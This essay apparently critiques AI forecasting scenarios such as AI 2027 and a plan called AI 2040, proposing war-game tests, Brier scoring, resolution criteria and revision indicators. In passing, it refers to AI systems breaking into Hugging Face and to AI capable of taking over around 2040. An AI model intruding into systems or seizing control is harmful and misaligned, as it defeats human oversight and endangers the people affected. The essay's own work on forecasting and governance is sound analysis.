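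The attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised this mixture of legal argument and deniable pressure, but they also found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or sent a personal message from one leader to another. Its pressure also sometimes seemed to rise whatever NATO did, and an opponent that behaves this way can't be used to test whether better terms would have changed its answer. These problems arose partly because the prompt penalised escalation and did not describe how Vladimir Putin makes decisions.

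War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that people should judge AI players against human players, who are also inconsistent, rather than against perfection. That is fair, and it suggests a way to divide the work between models and people. Before a session, an organiser could run the brief through several models a few hundred times, in different wordings, and collect the moves they propose. The models may find loopholes, which are just as real as the ones people find. During the session, people should still make the decisions, such as whether to admit the inspectors.

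### A worked test

*Is it Actually a Deal?* asked whether a senior official would sign an agreement that had no procedure for settling disputes, and nobody answered. A role-play exercise can test this by giving some groups an agreement with such a procedure and other groups an agreement without one.

The organiser recruits 96 people and divides them into 24 groups of four. Every group plays the Chinese leadership in 2029: the leader, the security chief, the technology minister and the foreign minister. Nobody plays the United States, because Plan A already stipulates what Washington does and a script keeps the American offer consistent. Twelve groups, chosen at random, read an offer in which the leaders settle disputes by bargaining. The other twelve read the same offer with one extra paragraph adding the 90-day suspension and joint panel suggested for the 2031 dispute.

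Lamparth and colleagues used random assignment in a similar way, varying the accuracy of a new weapon, its crew's training and China's posture. Only China's posture affected the expert teams' choices.

Each session takes about two hours:

1. Each player reads the offer alone and writes down whether to admit the inspectors, admit them with changes or refuse, giving the main reason and the best alternative they rejected.
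2. The group talks for 40 minutes, and the leader records a decision.
3. The facilitator announces that six months have passed. In groups that refused, the leader has since been overruled and the inspectors are in the country. They now ask to enter a data centre that the army also uses. The players write down their answers before they discuss them.
4. In the debrief, the organiser asks what the players misunderstood and whether they guessed what the test was about.

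The written answers show whether a group refused because most of its members wanted to or because one confident player persuaded the others. The facilitator shouldn't know which offer a group has read, since even a facial expression could influence the group. The organiser should split China specialists evenly between the two versions. Ideally, a few groups would play in Chinese and consist of people who have worked in Chinese ministries, universities or state companies. Some of them may not feel free to portray their leaders frankly, even anonymously, so the organiser should also report these groups' moves separately.

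Before the first session, Plan A publishes a list of which results would lead to a revision of its story. An answer of "admit with changes" counts as a refusal if the American script rules out those changes.

| Result | Revision |
|---|---|
| At least 4 of the 12 groups with Plan A's own terms refuse for a reason that the story doesn't answer and that outside China specialists find plausible | China refuses the first offer, and the authors explain what changes its mind |
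| At least 5 more groups admit the inspectors with the dispute procedure than without it | The deal includes a dispute procedure |
| At least 4 of the 24 groups turn the inspectors away from the army's data centre | The terms define which shared sites inspectors may enter |

These thresholds commit the authors to revising at set points. They are not probability estimates, so four refusals out of 12 don't imply a one-third chance that China refuses. Publishing the thresholds in advance stops the authors from deciding afterwards that the players who refused had misunderstood.

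The second threshold also has to allow for luck. If the procedure made no difference and every group was equally likely to admit or refuse the inspectors, a gap of five or more groups in the procedure's favour would still appear about 3 per cent of the time. This false-alarm rate is low, but the test could easily miss a real effect. If the procedure raised the share of groups admitting inspectors from 50 to 80 per cent, a test with 24 groups would show a gap that large only about 35 per cent of the time. With 48 groups and a threshold of seven, the test would detect the same effect about 60 per cent of the time, with a similar false-alarm rate. That would take 192 players, fewer than the 214 experts who played the Taiwan game.

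## Comparing the scenario with events

A role-play exercise tests how people pretending to be officials respond to a plan. Reviewers can later compare the scenario with how real officials respond, but this tests the scenario only if someone has written down beforehand what would count as a correct prediction.

### Turning a sentence into a forecast question

According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* has Congress pass an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that doesn't fundamentally change the situation. The law comes two years before the stipulated deal with China, so reviewers can treat it as an ordinary prediction.

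If Congress added three paragraphs about AI reporting to a defence bill in December 2027, supporters of the scenario would say its forecast had come true, and critics would disagree. Resolution criteria settle the question before anyone knows which answer they would prefer, by specifying the rule, source and date used to decide whether a forecast came true.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A federal law requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their models' risks or safety tests, or report them to a federal agency |
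| Date | The bill becomes law between 1 January and 31 December 2027, even if its duties start later |
| Source | The text of the law on Congress.gov |
| Counts | A section of a larger law, such as the annual defence bill |
| Doesn't count | Executive orders, state laws, bills that pass only one chamber, rules only for AI that the government buys |
| Probability | 70 per cent, recorded on 31 December 2026 |
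| Judges | Two people from outside the team, with a third if they disagree |

The 70 per cent is invented for the example. The Brier score measures how far such a forecast was from what happened. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better:

- If Congress passes the law, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
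- If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent expects an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), but would expect a worse 0.25 after claiming 90 per cent to sound confident. Some scorecards add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure, so a scorecard should specify which version it uses.

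The claim that the law changes little needs its own question, such as whether any leading company delays or withdraws a model within a year because of the law. A forecast that joins two events is hard to grade. The State of AI Report correctly predicted that opposition to data centres would become an American campaign issue, but gave itself only partial credit because the forecast also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results.

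### Grading AI 2027's first year

*AI 2027* provides the best-documented test of this kind of scenario so far. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it divided the real speed of change by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

Overall, events had moved at 58 to 66 per cent of the predicted pace, which the AI Futures Project summarised as 65 per cent. In the story, the rapid takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

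The headline figure depends on how the graders weight the items. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, because it thought compute was weaker evidence of how fast AI was advancing. That choice made its own record look worse, so it was probably not self-serving, but a team could avoid doubts about its motives by publishing the weights with the predictions.

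Some grades also depend on which version of the forecast graders use. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the original timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph that the project had shared. Graders would therefore count the forecast as a hit if they used the model and a miss if they used the graph.

AI's effect on the speed of AI research was graded as behind schedule mainly because the estimate of its starting level had been revised down. METR's first trial of AI coding tools, published after *AI 2027*, found that developers took longer when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project therefore lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. In the project's replies to readers, an author said this arguably made the grade too harsh.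 A better scorecard would grade the starting level and the change since then separately.

### Disputes over vague items

The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule, and readers questioned several of those grades. *AI 2027* said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean retraining them every day or week on the latest news, and proposed a grade of B or B−. An author replied that the story has that kind of learning only in early 2027, but "frequently" could equally describe a new release every two months.

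*AI 2027* also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The graders thought the real lead was zero to two months but didn't say which company was ahead. The same reader objected that nobody could check that estimate, because different companies now lead in different areas. Another reader asked how predictions about Agent-1, the story's first powerful model, could count as correct when the original graph implied a time horizon that no real system had reached.

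Other predictions could hardly fail. The AI Futures Project noted that a long passage on how companies train models was already true at publication and called it "an easy one". Such items should get no credit, because they would raise a scenario's score even if its forecasts were bad.

An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. It concluded that progress was only about a month behind, and acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. But August ended five months after the scenario was published, so events took six months to cover five months of the story. That is about 83 per cent of the predicted pace, and if it continued, the delay would be much longer by 2027.

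### AI 2027's record up to November 2026

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to 70 to 90 per cent. Events may have sped up, but the list of predictions had also changed. The project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark and late-2025 compute predictions, and graded AI's effect on research inside companies separately from its effect outside them. One of the dropped benchmark predictions had been far off, so removing it would have raised the average even if nothing else had changed. A reviewer should ask for the new grade on both the old and new lists.

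Then, in November, one important measure moved ahead of the scenario. After an 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

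The conversion can easily be reproduced from METR's central figure, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Adding 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase to the original rate of 1 gives an AI contribution of about 1.7-fold. But under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, which would put AI's contribution between roughly 1.1-fold and 2.5-fold. The public report also omits the evidence behind METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

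Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast gets a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible. Lifland and colleagues reported the figure themselves and discussed in their post why the model might have been wrong. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would give up its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50 per cent and complains that many forecasters should have updated months earlier.

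As of November 2026, *AI 2027* therefore looks somewhat slow compared with events on its August average, but early on the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected superhuman coders to take longer than the scenario did, wrote a year after its publication that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

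### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Much of the AI Futures Project's reputation comes from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The story "held up well", according to his AI Futures Project biography. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who missed the publication date might take the story for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

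That is impressive for a story that described popular chatbots more than a year before ChatGPT. Some of its predictions were too cautious. In the story, AI reaches expert level at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The predictions about society were less accurate. In the story, propaganda and censorship by AI help split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, but the internet has not split that completely.

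These favourable verdicts come from Kokotajlo's own organisation and from a co-author of *AI 2027*, and neither is a scorecard with probabilities. As with war games, people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. If 50 people had guessed at random, the best would probably still look skilled. *AI 2027* is fairer evidence of Kokotajlo's skill because people were following it before they knew how it would turn out.

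### Predicting AI and predicting politics

Plan A's authors graded their own predictions, and the grades suggest that they forecast politics less accurately than technology. Reviewers need to know this because Plan A depends on what governments do.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% at the start | Capability |
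| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index | Capability |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Business |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 | Business |
| China merges its AI projects and gives compute top priority by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Politics |
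| AI becomes much more important to the public | The chosen survey showed no progress | Politics |

The AI Futures Project calls its prediction about public concern its "biggest predictive error". It suspects that it chose the wrong survey question, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The project may be right, but switching to a better question after seeing the result is a poor way to defend a prediction.

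Two political misses are a small sample, but there is good reason to expect political forecasts to be less accurate. Coding scores and revenue follow trends that a forecaster can extend, whereas a decision by the Chinese leadership may have no trend behind it. A reviewer should therefore put considerable trust in the scenario's forecasts of how capable AI will be in 2028 and much less in its forecasts of whether Beijing will accept inspectors.

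### When nobody adopts the policy

Plan A puts the chance of its scenario happening at 3 to 15 per cent. If that estimate is right, there is at least an 85 per cent chance that nobody will be able to score its predictions about the 2030s. Forecasting platforms cancel a conditional question when its condition fails, and a reviewer should do the same. If Plan A is not adopted, that would not count for or against the claim that inspections would work.

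Even if governments adopted Plan A, the outcome wouldn't fully test it. They would be most likely to adopt it after a frightening accident, and fear might lead them to keep an agreement they would otherwise abandon. If the deal then lasted, observers could easily credit its inspections when the accident was the actual cause.

Reviewers can still score much of the scenario. The events before adoption include the 2027 law and a 2028 election in which AI is the biggest issue. The preconditions include a chip register and some practice at inspection, and engineers can test verification equipment with or without a signed treaty. Network taps had reached one rack by the end of 2026, so a reviewer can check whether they cover 100 racks by the end of 2027.

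Partial adoption is especially useful because it can test parts of Plan A without an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American companies include a rule that only models finished at least nine months earlier may automate AI research, and another that reserves perhaps 70 per cent of compute for serving outside customers. In November, AI Futures Project posts added proposals for verified disclosure of how companies divide their compute and for reallocating it. If one company cut its research compute by four fifths and its progress hardly slowed, that would cast serious doubt on Plan A's estimate of how strongly compute limits research.

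A reviewer can test the claim that the deal would last from 2029 to 2040 against comparable past agreements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years, START I 15, New START 12 and the Iran deal a little over two, counting from entry into force until the agreement expired or a party suspended or left it. Three of the four lasted more than 11 years, but a different list could give a very different rate, so the reviewer should write the rule for which agreements to include before looking up how long each one lasted.

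### Choosing indicators and committing to revisions

An early indicator is an event that would show, well before 2029, whether the scenario is going wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows one way to find indicators. It makes Anthropic's loose prediction of "powerful AI" precise enough to be proved wrong, then works out what would have to happen along the way for the prediction to be likely.

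An indicator is useful if it is much more likely to occur when the plan is workable than when it isn't. Suppose a reviewer gives a 50 per cent chance that China would accept inspectors in 2029. The reviewer also gives a trial visit to one civilian data centre by the end of 2028 a 60 per cent chance if China would accept inspectors and a 15 per cent chance if it wouldn't. A visit would then raise the reviewer's estimate from 50 per cent to 80, and the absence of one would lower it to 32. If the two chances were 60 and 55 per cent, a visit would raise the estimate only to about 52 per cent, however much attention it got.

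An indicator is useful only if the writers say in advance what they would revise in response to it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does something close to this for another well-known forecast of AGI by 2027. It grades three major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. A prescriptive scenario can also specify which part of the plan would change. For Plan A, a list of indicators and the changes they would prompt might look like this.

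| Indicator | Deadline | Result that forces a revision | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | End of 2027 | Outside auditors find that a leading company's AI does nearly all its research | Start with a domestic pause and redo the estimates of success |
| Federal transparency law | End of 2027 | Congress passes none | Explain where the government gets its information in 2028 |
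| AI as an election issue | June 2028 | Fewer than one voter in ten names AI as a top issue in a survey chosen now | Find another reason for the president to propose a deal |
| Network taps | Mid-2028 | No test covers a whole data centre | Limit the first year's inspections to visits, chip registers and slower connections |
| Trial inspection | End of 2028 | China and the US have not exchanged a visit | Have China refuse the first offer |

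The thresholds are suggestions, and specialists could improve them. Each row should also have a single forecast. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project gave two figures for the time horizon that would match AI 2027's pace at the end of that year. Its old model gave about three working weeks, and its new one gave about a year, roughly 17 times as long. A horizon of two months would be longer than the first figure but far shorter than the second, so a reader reasonably asked which was the prediction.

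Indicators can also stop working. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains why METR had to change its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Some developers held back work because they expected AI to accelerate it, and many ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. A scenario should therefore name a substitute for each important measure before the original fails.

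### Comparing the authors with outside forecasters

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone, because some questions are easy. Hit rates have the same problem. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48 per cent would be excellent for long shots and poor for near-certainties, and without probabilities nobody can tell which these forecasts were.

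Asking other forecasters the same questions provides a baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, as well as forecasters with strong records. A coordinator could offer the panel the question about the transparency law with the same wording and deadline. If the panel said 30 per cent and the scenario's team said 70, the team would score 0.09 and the panel 0.49 if Congress passed the law, and the scores would be reversed if it didn't.

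One question would give almost no evidence of whether the team forecasts better than the panel. Suppose the team gives every event a 70 per cent chance, which is the true probability, and the panel gives 30 per cent. About 20 independent questions would then be enough for the team's advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the panel gave 50 per cent, it would take more than 80. The coordinator should therefore concentrate on questions where the two disagree sharply, and should avoid asking ten versions of the same question about chips, because their outcomes would not be independent.

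The wording of the forecasts must also match on whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume there won't be one, whereas most panels forecast when AI will actually arrive, slowdowns included. If panellists expect a pause, their dates will be later even if they agree with the project about the technology.

A panel's forecasts are useful for comparison with a scenario, but they can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81 per cent, and *AI 2027* also overestimated it. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so an independent group should run any contest between the AI Futures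 Project's forecasts and a panel's.

### Keeping track of versions

To score a scenario, a reviewer must know what it predicted before the event. Each published version needs a number, a date and a permanent copy, and each change needs a reason and a note of which conclusions it affects. The online *Errata* for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists each mistake with its edition, page and correction, so a reader with an old copy can see what changed.

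The AI Futures Project has added dated notes to its work to explain changes and clarifications, which is good practice. A May 2025 notice in its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) says that Lifland had changed the model after feedback and that his timelines had lengthened noticeably but not greatly. When readers kept treating 2027 as a firm prediction, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a dated clarification to *AI 2027* instead of quietly rewording it.

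Lifland has also published how his own views have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes his median dates for AI that matches top experts, along with his reasons.

| Date of estimate | Median | Lifland's reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the model gave shorter timelines than he expected |
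| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave early dates, but he allowed for faults in it |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from the new model |

A year after the last of these, he and his colleagues each gave at least a 35 per cent chance of such AI before 2028. The change is very large, but readers can trace it to stated evidence only because the project kept its earlier estimates.

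*AI 2040*'s public log of corrections had no entry after 23 September 2026 when Hamamoto checked it on 29 October. A log should include known weaknesses as well as repaired ones. In a comment on the AI Futures Project post announcing the plan, one author agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems wise enough to take over in 2040, and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". That comment matters more to the ending than most corrected figures, but someone who read only the scenario would not see it.

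### Honest updates and protective ones

Reviewers can examine even a small update to a forecast. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, Kokotajlo discussed with Lawfare a rise in his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent. His odds rose from about 0.18 to 0.22, which implies that he considered the incident about 1.24 times as likely in a world where governments go on to adopt the plan as in one where they don't. That seems reasonable, since the scenario relies on AI scares to change minds in Washington.

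If nobody adopts Plan A, an estimate of 15 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.02 and an estimate of 18 per cent gets 0.03, so the outcome would barely distinguish them. The estimate also needs a deadline and a definition of adoption that settles, for example, whether a treaty with inspections but without public research counts. Without that definition, almost any agreement with China could later pass for Plan A.

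In an honest update, the forecaster states the mistake and accepts what follows from it. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the forecaster says that he had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but that it turned out to be about 20 times as long. He links to the earlier post so that readers can see the error. A protective change keeps the conclusion but makes it harder to test, for example by dropping a failed item, widening a definition or adding an exception after the event.

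Some changes could be either clarifications or excuses. Making forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown was a sensible clarification, because the project's forecasting models never included one. It also gives the project an excuse if AI arrives later than forecast. Companies delay AI models for many reasons, and a forecaster could call any of those delays a slowdown. The project can guard against this by defining now how long a pause must last, and how many companies must join it, before the forecast no longer applies.

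The November 2026 update is a harder test. *AI 2040* now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about two years before the story's deal. In response, it calls for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. Because this changes the order of events, and the original case already included a reason to act soon, keeping the recommendation isn't suspicious in itself.

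But the recommendation is still based on Lifland's earlier estimates of how Plan A would turn out, which assume a start in early 2029 and about six years between automated coding and AI capable of taking over. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, governments will have far less time to build verification equipment, and the other plans' chances will change too. The next version of the scenario should include new estimates for all the plans, calculated from the new date, alongside the July figures, even if Plan A no longer comes first.
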